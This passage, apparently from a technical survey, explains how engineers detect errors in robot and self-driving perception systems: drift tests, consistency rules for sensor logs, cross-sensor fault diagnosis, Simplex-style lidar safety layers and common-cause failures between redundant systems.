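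One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares two lists of numbers, such as the classifier's confidence scores on old and new pictures. For every possible score, it computes the share of each list below that score, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the largest gap is at a score of 0.8, with 20 per cent of the old scores and 30 per cent of the new ones below it. With 1,000 pictures in each batch, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.06 only one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.10 counts as a shift. With 100 pictures in each batch, the limit is about 0.19, so the same gap does not count as a shift.

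A robot can collect 1,000 frames in under two minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the test assumes they are independent. Pictures taken minutes apart fit that assumption better but delay the alarm by hours. Even then, a robot that runs the test once an hour at this setting will get a false alarm about every twenty hours. Batch tests are therefore more useful for deciding when to send a robot for inspection than for stopping its gripper. They also detect changes that cause no errors, such as a new tablecloth that slightly lowers the confidence scores.

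The simplest way for the owner to estimate how many labels are wrong is to average the network's confidence: if the average is 0.82, about 82 per cent of the labels should be right. The error of this estimate cannot exceed the expected calibration error, because gaps between confidence and accuracy in different bins can cancel out in the average but cannot grow. In the experiment by Hekler and colleagues, ConvNeXt had a calibration error of 0.016 on familiar ImageNet pictures after temperature scaling, so the estimate would have been off by at most 1.6 percentage points. On Ferdous's darkest food photographs, the average confidence would have given an estimate of 87 per cent, but the true accuracy was 22 per cent.

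Garg and colleagues' threshold method counts low scores instead of averaging all scores. If 25 per cent of the pictures from the new house score below the threshold set in the old house, the estimated error rate is 25 per cent.

Average confidence can give the wrong error rate for a new house even when the network was perfectly calibrated in the old one. In the earlier example of the glasses and cups, the network's confidence would be 0.875 for pictures with a highlight and 0.75 for those without. Its average confidence over the new pictures is then 0.8225, which implies an error rate of 17.75 per cent. That is correct under covariate shift, but under label shift the true rate is 26 per cent. Labelling 300 randomly chosen pictures from the new house would usually show which rate is right, since an error rate measured on that many is normally within about five percentage points of the true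 one.

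## Recorded sensor data: checking outputs for consistency

Engineers can find errors in a robot's log without labels, because the images are in time order and often come with readings from other sensors. Objects do not vanish, turn into something else or jump several metres between consecutive frames. If they do in a detector's output, it has probably made an error in at least one of the frames. Cheng and colleagues count such checks among the indirect ways of finding errors, along with comparing sensors and applying physical laws.

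Earlier methods also checked outputs for consistency. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Ramanagopal and colleagues that used two cameras. It transferred each detection from one camera's image to the other's and treated an object detected in only one image as a possible miss. Yang and colleagues needed only one camera. They took a network that locates an object's parts, ran it on an image and on its mirror image, and found that the mismatch between the two outputs correlated strongly with the true error.

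### Three rules for a log

Suppose the log lists the objects that the camera detector reported in every frame t, each with a class, a box and a track number that stays the same while the tracker follows the object. An engineer can then write three rules:

1. Presence: if a track appears in frames t − 1 and t + 1, it must appear in frame t.
2. Class: if a track appears in frames t and t + 1, it must have the same class in both.
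3. Range: if the object in a camera box should be d metres away, the box must contain at least n lidar or radar returns from between d − m and d + m metres.

The class rule matters for safety, since changing labels played a part in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018. The range rule needs an estimate of d, which the engineer can get from the size of the box. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a person 1.7 metres tall as 85 pixels high at a distance of 20 metres. If the lidar returns in that box come from 8 metres away, the figure is only 68 centimetres tall and may be a picture on a poster. The number n has to fall with distance, because a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart sideways and 0.4 degrees apart vertically hits a person nearly 90 times at 20 metres but only three or four times at 100 metres.

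In the invented log below, a car is stopped at a junction and a cyclist is waiting 20 metres away. The frames are half a second apart. The last two columns show two possible sets of lidar readings from the direction where the cyclist should be.

| Frame | Camera detector | Lidar range if the detector missed the cyclist | Lidar range if a van hid the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyclist, 0.91 | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |
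| 2 | Cyclist, 0.90 | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |
| 3 | Nothing | 20.1 m | 12.3 m |
| 4 | Cyclist, 0.88 | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |
| 5 | Cyclist, 0.89 | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |

The presence rule flags frame 3 because the track appears in frames 2 and 4. If the lidar still measures something at 20.1 metres, the alarm is correct. But a passing van could also have hidden the cyclist. A five-metre van travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres from the car, would hide the cyclist completely for about 0.4 seconds. The alarm would then be false, because the detector was right to report nothing. The presence rule cannot distinguish the two cases, because the detector's output is the same in both. An engineer can remove the false alarm by having the rule also require lidar returns near the expected range before it flags a frame.

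The rule works better on a log than on a moving car. It needs frame 4 to check frame 3, so the alarm comes half a second late. If the detector loses the cyclist for good after frame 2, the alarm never comes. A rule that every object in the previous frame must also be in the current one reacts at once, but it also raises a false alarm whenever an object leaves the picture.

### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned rules of this kind into short programs. A model assertion takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a number for the severity of the suspected error, with 0 for no alarm. Four of their assertions concern road scenes:

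- Flicker fires when an object disappears and soon returns.
- Appear fires when an object shows up only briefly.
- Multibox fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily.
- Agree projects the boxes of a lidar model onto the camera picture and fires when the two models disagree.

None of the assertions took more than 60 lines of code. The researchers ran flicker, appear and multibox on night-time street video, using SSD, a 2016 detector trained on still photographs. They ran agree on the NuScenes driving data. For each assertion, they checked 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand. The model's output was wrong in 96 per cent of the cases for flicker, 88 per cent for appear, 100 per cent for multibox and 98 per cent for agree. In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the error was in the step that links boxes from frame to frame.

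In one multibox case, SSD drew three trucks where there was one. In one agree case, SSD missed a car and the lidar model drew too large a box around a truck. Some of the errors had confidence scores as high as the 94th percentile of all boxes in the video, so a low-confidence alarm would have missed them.

These percentages are the share of alarms that were right, and they don't measure how many errors the checks missed. A smaller test on human labels suggests that the checks can miss many. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 frames of the street video from the firm Scale AI. Of the 469 boxes, 32 had the wrong class. An assertion that followed each object and checked that its class stayed the same caught four of the 32. This check cannot detect an error if a labeller gives a vehicle the same wrong class every time.

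The shares of alarms that are correct would probably also be lower with a newer detector, because it makes fewer errors. If its output flickered a tenth as often and false alarms stayed as frequent, only about 71 per cent of the flicker alarms would be correct.

Flagged frames can also help improve the detector. A program can fill the gap in frame 3 with a box halfway between those in frames 2 and 4 and use that box as a training label. Training SSD on 1,000 extra frames, 750 of them flagged for flicker, raised its average precision on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9 with no new human labels.

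The frame rate limits which rules an engineer can use. NuScenes has two labelled frames per second, which Kang and colleagues judged too few for the flicker and appear checks. At ten frames per second, a cyclist 1.8 metres long who crosses at 5 metres per second moves half a metre between frames, so consecutive boxes still overlap by about 72 per cent. At two frames per second, the cyclist moves 2.5 metres and the boxes do not overlap at all, so a rule against jumps flags a correct track.

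### Learning what is normal from old labels

With hand-written assertions, an engineer must decide which speeds to flag and which alarms to check first. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, replaced these decisions with statistics. Their system, Fixy, learns from existing labels how often each volume and speed occurs for cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles. The user writes a few lines of code to compute each of these features.

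Fixy then scores every new track by averaging the logarithms of these learned values. In the paper's example, a truck's boxes in two frames have volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, and it moves at 2 metres per second. The learned values are 0.37 and 0.39 for the volumes and 0.21 for the speed, so the score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17. If the second box were far too large and the speed implausible, with values of 0.02 and 0.01, the score would fall to −3.17.

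A plausible track that a lidar model found but no human labelled is probably a missing label, so Fixy puts the most plausible tracks first when reviewers are looking for missing labels. To find the model's own errors, it reverses the ranking.

Kang and colleagues searched two driving logs for objects that the human labellers had missed completely. In the public Lyft log, 69 per cent of Fixy's top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with 32 per cent for a hand-written consistency assertion with its alarms in random order and 39 per cent with the most confident first. In a log from the researchers' own organisation, Fixy reached 76 per cent. The assertion reached 49 per cent in random order but came close to Fixy, at 71 per cent, when ordered by confidence. The researchers also searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects, 18 of which were among Fixy's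 top ten candidates per class.

Professional vendors had labelled both logs, yet 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes had objects with no label, including moving cars within 20 metres of the vehicle. This affects every experiment that takes such labels as the ground truth. When a detector correctly finds one of these cars, the benchmark wrongly counts the detection as a ghost object. If a monitor then correctly raises no alarm, it is scored as having missed an error.

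One of the omissions was a motorcycle close to the car, which was visible for only a fraction of a second because other vehicles hid it. Both the labellers and an internal audit missed it. Occlusion can also make the simpler rules raise false alarms. If a detector had found the motorcycle, an assertion against objects that appear for less than a second would have flagged this correct and important detection.

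To find errors in a lidar model, the researchers first removed everything that the appear, flicker and multibox checks had caught in five Lyft scenes. Of Fixy's top ten remaining candidates, 82 per cent were errors, compared with 42 per cent for predictions chosen because their confidence was near the threshold. The model had 95 per cent confidence in some of the errors Fixy found. In one error, the boxes for a truck overlapped from frame to frame without a gap, but changed in a way that real trucks do not. Fixy can also flag correct detections, because it gives a low score to any vehicle larger than those in the old labels.

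Someone still has to review the flagged frames. An engineer could ask a vision-language model whether a van is hiding the cyclist in frame 3, but the answer would need checking, because such models often give wrong answers in confident language. A model that reviews the camera image also receives the same glare as the detector. The engineer could test the model on an exhaustively searched scene, like the one with 24 missing objects, and count how many known errors it confirms and how many correct outputs it rejects.

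### Rules in temporal logic

Two programmers can interpret a rule such as "objects must not flicker" differently. Writing the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, gives it one precise meaning, and a general program can then turn any rule written this way into a monitor. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents such a program for object detectors and trackers. Its language can refer to all objects in a frame, to their classes, confidence scores and bounding boxes, and to earlier or later frames.

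Their first rule requires consistent detections. With P for confidence and ● for "in the previous frame", it reads:

∀ id₁: (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ id₁ is away from the picture's edges) ⇒ ● ∃ id₂: (id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7)

In words, every object detected with a confidence above 0.8 that is not near an edge of the image must also have been detected in the previous frame, with a confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents false alarms from objects entering or leaving the image, but not from objects that first appear in the middle. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the detector immediately finds them with a confidence of 0.85, the rule flags a correct detection. A car that responded by ignoring the pedestrian would be more dangerous than one without a monitor.

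The second rule forbids jumps by requiring each box to overlap the same object's previous box by at least 30 per cent. The published formula for this rule contains a logical error. It requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it is the same object, the overlap is large enough. But "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so any other object in that frame satisfies the formula. Replacing "if A then B" with "A and B" would give the intended meaning.

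Many useful rules depend on later frames. Antonante and colleagues quote one that requires any object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 to still be classified as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. PerceMon stores as many frames as a rule needs, which delays the result by up to half a second for this rule at ten frames a second.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their two rules in the driving simulator CARLA, with a cyclist crossing a badly lit road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. They measured computing time but not how many errors the rules caught. A check took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule compares at once. For example, 20 objects give 400 ordered pairs to try, but 8,000 triples. *Formalizing and Evaluating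 Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) extends the language with more spatial relations and says the main difficulty is balancing what a rule can express against what a computer can check.

### Comparing camera, lidar and radar

A monitor that runs many comparisons between sensors can try to identify which one is wrong. In 2022, Antonante and colleagues tested this on obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open driving software. Apollo detects obstacles with a camera detector, a lidar detector, a radar detector and a fusion module that merges their results.

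The monitor runs three tests on the outputs of each of the six possible pairs of modules, 18 tests in all. The first counts the obstacles each module reports in the area both cover and fails if the numbers differ. The second matches each obstacle with the nearest one reported by the other module and fails if any two matched obstacles are 2.5 metres or more apart. The third fails if matched obstacles have different classes. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost elsewhere, the counts agree, but the position test will usually fail because it matches the ghost with the pedestrian.

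The researchers compared several ways of inferring the faults from the test results:

- The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all failed tests. If every comparison with the camera detector fails and the others pass, one faulty output explains the result, whereas blaming the other modules would take three. The version they ran ignores passed tests, and the theoretical guarantee on locating faults does not cover tests this weak.
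- The probabilistic method, a factor graph, also allows for false alarms and missed faults. It assumes that a test passes with a probability equal to the product of (1 − p_d) for each fault that is present and (1 − p_a) for each fault that is absent. Here p_d is the chance that the test detects that fault and p_a the chance of a false alarm. The method learns these values from examples and picks the most probable set of faults.
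- Four graph neural networks (GCN, GCNII, GIN and GraphSAGE) learn to predict the faults directly from the pattern of passed and failed tests.
- One simple baseline blames both modules whenever a test fails. The other blames the less trusted one, with radar trusted most, then fusion, lidar and camera.

Apollo drove through ten simulated scenarios, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road, at different times of day and in different weather. The simulator supplied the ground truth. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. "Which faults" scores a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the 16 possible faults, while "any fault" scores a single decision about whether any fault was present. The versions with two moments also compare each output with the previous one.

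| Method | Which faults, one moment | Which faults, two moments | Any fault, one moment | Any fault, two moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 93.6 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Deterministic | 91.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| Blame the less trusted | 92.4 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Blame both | 84.8 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| GCN | 92.3 | 91.8 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| GCNII | 87.6 | 92.6 | 68.5 | 78.8 |
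| GIN | 91.9 | 93.2 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 92.8 | 92.7 | 76.7 | 79.1 |

The factor graph was best at naming the faults, but only narrowly. On the single-moment test set of 165 samples, or 2,640 separate decisions, it got 12 more decisions right than GraphSAGE. Blaming the less trusted module did nearly as well without any training. High accuracy is also easier to reach when most of the 16 faults are absent most of the time. The factor graph named only 67 per cent of the actual faults (its recall), and 85 per cent of the faults it named were real.

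The factor graph was worse than the simple methods at raising an alarm, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple rule, raising the alarm as soon as one test fails, is enough to detect that something is wrong. The more elaborate methods are useful for deciding which sensor to ignore or which module to repair. Every method except GCNII needed less than four milliseconds, so computing time is no obstacle to either task.

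### Errors that pass every check

Another scenario put a deer on the road. As the car approached, the radar found the deer but the camera detector did not, so their outputs failed the comparison and the alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. A little later, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so their outputs matched, every test passed, and the alarm stopped until the deer came back into the radar's view.

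The factor graph's formula does not describe well what happens when two detectors miss the same object. If p_d is 0.9 for each of two faults, the formula gives a test a 1 per cent chance of passing when both are present and about 10 per cent when only one is. But when both detectors miss the same deer, the test always passes. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would keep a record of the deer and treat its sudden disappearance as unlikely. That works only because the radar had already detected the deer. An object that no detector ever finds has no track, so the presence rule has no earlier detection to compare with.

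A wrong label can be as stable as a correct one. The drinking glass in the kitchen example kept its wrong label in every frame, so it passed the presence and class rules. It would also pass the range rule if a depth sensor measured its distance correctly, because a glass and a cup in the same spot are equally far away. Adding more consistency checks will not catch an error that persists and that all the sensors share.

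### What replay leaves out

Replaying a log through a new monitor shows when the alarm would have sounded, but the recorded data can't show the effects of the robot's response. If a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared when the alarm sounds, one second later it is 3 metres behind the position where the log's next image was taken. From there, the camera might see past a parked van, or the detector might find the missed object on its own. If a kitchen robot responds by looking from the other side, the log has no images from that viewpoint.

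The deer experiment has the same gap, even though it took place in a simulator. The researchers calculated the stopping time but did not let the monitor control the brakes. At 8.43 metres per second, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop, so the first alarm left a lead time of about 5.8 seconds. In ten further runs in different light and weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. A car that released the brakes whenever the alarm stopped would have sped up again just as the deer disappeared from the radar. Whether it would still have stopped in time depends on the braking controller, which the experiment did not include.

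A false alarm does no harm when recorded data is replayed. On the road, it can make a car brake in front of other traffic, and a recording can't show how the drivers behind would react.

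## Experiments that compare learned perception with a simpler system

To avoid hitting a deer, a car only needs to detect that something solid is in its path and measure how far away it is, not recognise it as a deer. A simple program can often do this with a method that engineers can analyse step by step. Such a program is one kind of reference system, a simpler or physically different perception system whose output engineers compare with the learned system's output. When the two disagree, the simple program can raise an alarm or overrule the neural network.

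### Simple programs that guard complex ones

The idea comes from control software, where the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in 2001. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, Simplex combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A small verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while a slow method such as bubble sort can need 500 billion.

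No equally quick test can show whether a label in a picture is right. Sha notes that it may likewise be impossible to tell whether a controller's command is correct. A system can still execute the command safely if the simple controller can recover from the resulting state. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

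The switch has to happen early enough. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo points out that a driver who starts braking just before a wall cannot prevent a collision.

The slides also cover Sha's argument against having three teams each write a complex program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In his model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. If C is 1 and E is 10, a single program has a reliability of 0.905. Splitting that effort equally among three teams gives three programs with a reliability of 0.741 each, and a two-out-of-three vote among them reaches 0.833, even if they fail independently. Spending all the effort on one program a tenth as complex gives 0.990.

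By the formula in the slides, a vote is more reliable than a single program once the single program's reliability exceeds about 0.956, and safety systems need to be far more reliable than that. So although a single program is nearly always more reliable according to the slides, the case against voting depends largely on whether separately written programs fail independently.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Sha's architecture to automated driving. Baidu's Apollo 5.0 software drives the car, and a separate safety layer looks only for obstacles that Apollo has missed. The safety layer uses Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm with no neural network. The researchers focused on missed obstacles because the car's software had failed to detect an obstacle, or had ignored it, in all four fatal crashes for which they found public investigation reports.

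*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains why the safety layer can do without object classes. A car avoids collisions if it never enters the area that obstacles occupy, whether the obstacle is a truck or a deer. Height matters only when an object, such as an overhead sign, is completely above the car. Distance errors matter mainly when the algorithm places an obstacle too far away, because the car may then brake too late. If it places the obstacle too close, the car brakes early. The algorithm can also safely miss a vehicle behind a wall, as long as it detects the wall.

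### How lidar geometry guarantees detection

A rotating lidar has a column of lasers at slightly different angles and measures the distance to the first surface that each beam hits. Depth Clustering works up each column from the lowest beam and calculates the slope between each point and the one below it. On a flat road, the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in the experiments), the algorithm treats that point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

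In an invented example, the lidar is 2 metres above the road and has beams pointing 5, 4.5 and 4 degrees downwards. The 5-degree beam reaches the road at 22.9 metres. If a box 40 centimetres tall stands 24 metres away, the 4.5-degree beam hits it 11 centimetres above the road and the 4-degree beam hits it at 32 centimetres. The slope goes from 0 to 5.6 degrees at the first point on the box, then to 90 degrees between the two points on its vertical face, so the algorithm detects the box. The 4-degree beam would pass over a box 20 centimetres tall, so the slope would change by only 5.6 degrees and the algorithm would mistake the box for road.

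Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm always detects a vertical obstacle on flat ground if two neighbouring beams in a column hit it. The slope rises from 0 to some angle and then to 90 degrees, so at least one change must be 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits, the algorithm detects the obstacle only when the slope at that point exceeds the threshold. The paper extends these results to tilted surfaces, obstacles with a gap beneath them, sloping roads and small errors in the measured distance. For the lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives, the minimum detectable height was below half a metre at all distances up to 75 metres. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same condition, two consecutive lidar points, to air taxis.

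The guarantee requires the obstacle to be too wide to fit between two neighbouring beams. The Waymo lidar takes a reading every 0.136 degrees as it turns, so an obstacle 75 metres away must be at least about 18 centimetres wide. The simulated lidar in *Perception Simplex* takes one every degree, so the obstacle must be at least 37 centimetres wide at 21 metres and 1.75 metres wide at 100 metres. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, because the algorithm needs a piece of ground to start from. The Waymo lidar's beams cannot hit the road within 6.7 metres of the sensor, so detecting closer obstacles requires additional lidars mounted lower on the car.

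The most restrictive condition is that every beam that hits a solid surface within range must return a measurable signal. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can violate this condition, so the guarantee might not cover the drinking glass in the kitchen example, even as an object of unknown type. Rain, dust and fog weaken the beams. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. By that rule, the simulated lidar's 100-metre range would fall to 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. Its lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away, so in dense fog the guarantee would not hold at any speed.

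### From a missed obstacle to the brake

The safety layer compares its obstacles with Apollo's whenever either list changes. It represents each obstacle as a short line on the road, drawn through the obstacle's nearest point and perpendicular to the direction from the car. If Apollo's detections cover enough of that line at about the right distance, the safety layer counts the obstacle as detected and does nothing. It ignores any difference in class.

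If Apollo has missed the obstacle, the safety layer calculates the area the obstacle could reach while the car brakes, given the obstacle's measured position and speed and an assumed maximum acceleration. If that area overlaps the car's planned path, the safety layer applies the emergency brake.

Braking prevents the collision only if the car can stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. With a deceleration a, a delay L and a stopping distance D, the highest safe speed is

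v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulations the deceleration was 7.5 metres per second squared, the delay was 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The safe speed was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. This implies that the algorithm was certain to detect the car only within about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour would need a guaranteed range of about 87 metres, and therefore a lidar with more closely spaced beams.

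The limit of 17.71 metres per second is slightly too high. The calculation assumes a computing time of 0.01 seconds for the safety layer, but the longest times the researchers measured add up to 0.048 seconds. It also allows only 0.1 metres for distance errors, whereas the researchers accepted errors of over a metre at a distance of 21 metres in their tests on recorded data. Correcting both assumptions lowers the limit to about 17.0 metres per second.

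The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away. If an oncoming car or a deer running into the road is too close when the algorithm first detects it, braking can reduce the speed of the collision but not prevent it.

### Tests on recorded and simulated drives

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the Waymo data. The labels contained 98,224 obstacles, counted separately in each frame. Of these, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the guarantee to apply. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections, and the researchers inspected the remaining 163 possible misses by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels, such as boxes larger than the vehicle inside. The other 10 involved a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes in consecutive frames. The researchers concluded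 that the algorithm had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles.

This is good evidence that the geometry works with real sensor data, but weaker evidence of how rare misses are. If the 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate was below 1 in 2,500. But most objects appear in many frames, so the cases are not independent and the upper limit on the miss rate is higher. The researchers who developed the analysis also judged the doubtful cases. Labels are often wrong, as Kang and colleagues found in other driving data, but a reviewer who did not know which boxes came from the algorithm would have been more convincing.

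The simulations tested the whole chain, including the brakes, in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what its sensors measure next. The car approached a stationary vehicle in its path from ten starting distances between 10 and 100 metres, at eight starting speeds between 5 and 40 metres per second. The researchers ran each combination ten times under each of three conditions, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first condition, Apollo drove without the safety layer. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which gave the best possible result for safety. In the third, the researchers injected errors into Apollo's output so that it failed to report the vehicle, and the safety layer had to respond.

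At the three starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the safety layer's results with injected errors were the same as those of full braking from the start. Some collisions were unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop, so it will hit a vehicle 10 metres away. At higher speeds, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate full braking, as the theory predicts. It still prevented some collisions, partly because the algorithm often detects obstacles from further away than its guaranteed distance.

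Apollo 5.0 dates from 2019, but a newer network would probably have made little difference, because the researchers created the errors by hand. Using handmade errors is also the experiment's main limitation. When a real network misses a vehicle in fog, the lidar may miss it too. In the simulation, the lidar worked normally every time Apollo failed, so the results cannot show how often both would fail together.

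### A depth sensor as a source of labels

A reference system can be useful even if only one robot in a fleet has it. In *IVOA* (Introspective Vision for Obstacle Avoidance), Rabiee and Biswas (2019) used a depth sensor to train a monitor for robots that have only cameras. Their robot detected obstacles by stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. The stereo vision program was not a neural network, but it could still miss obstacles or report ones that weren't there.

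They mounted a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light, next to the stereo cameras and drove the robot by joystick. For each pair of pictures, both systems had to decide whether points on a grid in front of the robot were free of obstacles within a radius of 10 centimetres. Treating the Kinect as correct gives four possible labels:

| | Stereo vision reports an obstacle | Stereo vision reports free floor |
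|---|---|---|
| **Kinect reports an obstacle** | Correct detection | Missed obstacle |
| **Kinect reports free floor** | Ghost obstacle | Correctly free |

The paper's summary describes these disagreements as differences between the plans that the two sensors produce, but the program actually compares individual points on the floor. It therefore also records errors outside the robot's planned path. This produces more training examples, but it counts a falsely detected obstacle in a distant corner the same as one directly ahead.

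For each point, the program cut a 100-by-100-pixel square from the left camera's picture and stored it with the label. A neural network then learned to predict the label from the square alone, so developers can copy the trained network to robots that have no depth sensor. To estimate the network's uncertainty, Rabiee and Biswas ran each square through it 20 times with dropout and measured how much the predictions varied. A full picture contains more than 1,000 overlapping squares, so checking all of them takes over 20,000 runs of the network.

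The data came from 1.4 kilometres of driving on carpet, tile, asphalt and concrete, indoors and outdoors, and included about six million squares. The test data came from separate drives. The network's accuracy, averaged over the four labels, was about 90 per cent. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain 30 per cent of cases, accuracy rose to over 96 per cent. A robot cannot discard a patch of floor in front of it, so it would have to treat those cases as alarms or look again.

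The average gives each label the same weight, although correct outputs are usually far more common than errors on a working robot, so it doesn't show what share of alarms would be right. But the monitor gives more information than a single alarm. When it failed to predict a missed obstacle, its output usually still indicated that an obstacle was there. A planner could compare that with the stereo program's output of free floor and treat the contradiction as a warning.

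The monitor also helped to explain the errors. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the squares it flagged most confidently and found two main types: reflections and glare on the floor, and dark strips at the bottom of walls. A developer could use these groups to choose new test scenes or decide where to improve the stereo program.

Training depends on accurate Kinect readings, but sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the researchers could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. The training data therefore lacks many of the conditions in which glare would cause errors in the stereo cameras' output, and a robot could leave the laboratory with a monitor that was never trained on those conditions. The researchers suggest using a 3D lidar as the supervisor instead, which would be better but more expensive.

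IVOA tested its monitor only on recorded data and left its connection to the robot's planner for later work. An earlier system by Daftry and colleagues, in *Introspective Perception* (2016), used a failure predictor while controlling a drone that flew among trees at 1.5 metres per second. With the predictor, the drone flew significantly farther before the pilot had to intervene. Unlike IVOA's monitor, the predictor gave one score for a whole picture and could not indicate where the error was.

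### How often two systems fail together

Suppose a camera network and a lidar algorithm each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. But if the lidar algorithm misses a tenth of the objects that the camera network misses, both miss the same object once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Two systems can miss the same object more often than their separate miss rates suggest, even if neither affects the other. Suppose 1 per cent of objects appear in heavy fog, where each system independently misses 10 per cent of them, and both systems detect everything in clear air. Each system then misses 1 object in 1,000 overall. Multiplying those rates suggests that both would miss the same object 1 time in 1,000,000. But both miss 1 per cent of the objects in fog, which is 1 in 10,000 of all objects. Engineers call this a common-cause failure,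 because one condition makes two supposedly separate systems fail together.

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions and combining their outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) compared the failures of 27 versions of a program written separately from the same requirements. They ran a million tests on each version, and many versions failed in the same way on the same input, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded systems programmers. So many shared failures would have been extremely unlikely if the versions failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

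Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Their conclusion covered only the problem they had set. A vote can still help when failures are partly shared, but an engineer cannot calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates.

The question has returned because language models make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But those versions are not necessarily independent. In other early experiments, many shared faults came from the specification that all the teams used. Two vision networks can share a comparable fault, such as having no category for dogs.

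Evidence from perception systems also points to shared errors, but gives no reliable rate. Rabiee and Biswas trained their monitor for a second stereo program, which reconstructs the whole scene instead of checking selected points. In one example scene, both programs mistook a reflection on the tiles for a hole in the ground, but only the first missed a blank wall. Both used the same cameras, so changing the method removed one error and left the other. Different sensors can share errors too. In the simulation by Antonante and colleagues, Apollo's camera and lidar detectors both missed the deer. Beemelmanns and colleagues applied corruptions that worsened calibration for both cameras and lidar, but calibration does not show whether the two detectors missed the same objects.

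Developers can measure the overlap between camera and lidar misses without collecting millions of objects. They can take 100 objects that the camera missed and count how many the lidar also missed. If the camera misses 1 object in 1,000, finding those 100 requires about 100,000 labelled objects. The expected number of shared misses is 0.1 if the lidar also misses 1 in 1,000 and the errors are independent, but 10 if the lidar misses a tenth of what the camera misses. The sample must include fog, low sun and rain, because data from clear days could make the errors look independent when they are not.

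Proving an extremely low joint failure rate is much harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two systems fail together less than once in a million objects, developers would need about three million independent cases without a joint failure. Life-critical software often requires even lower rates. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently at that level. They also find the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence too weak.

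### False alarms, plastic bags and conflicting reports

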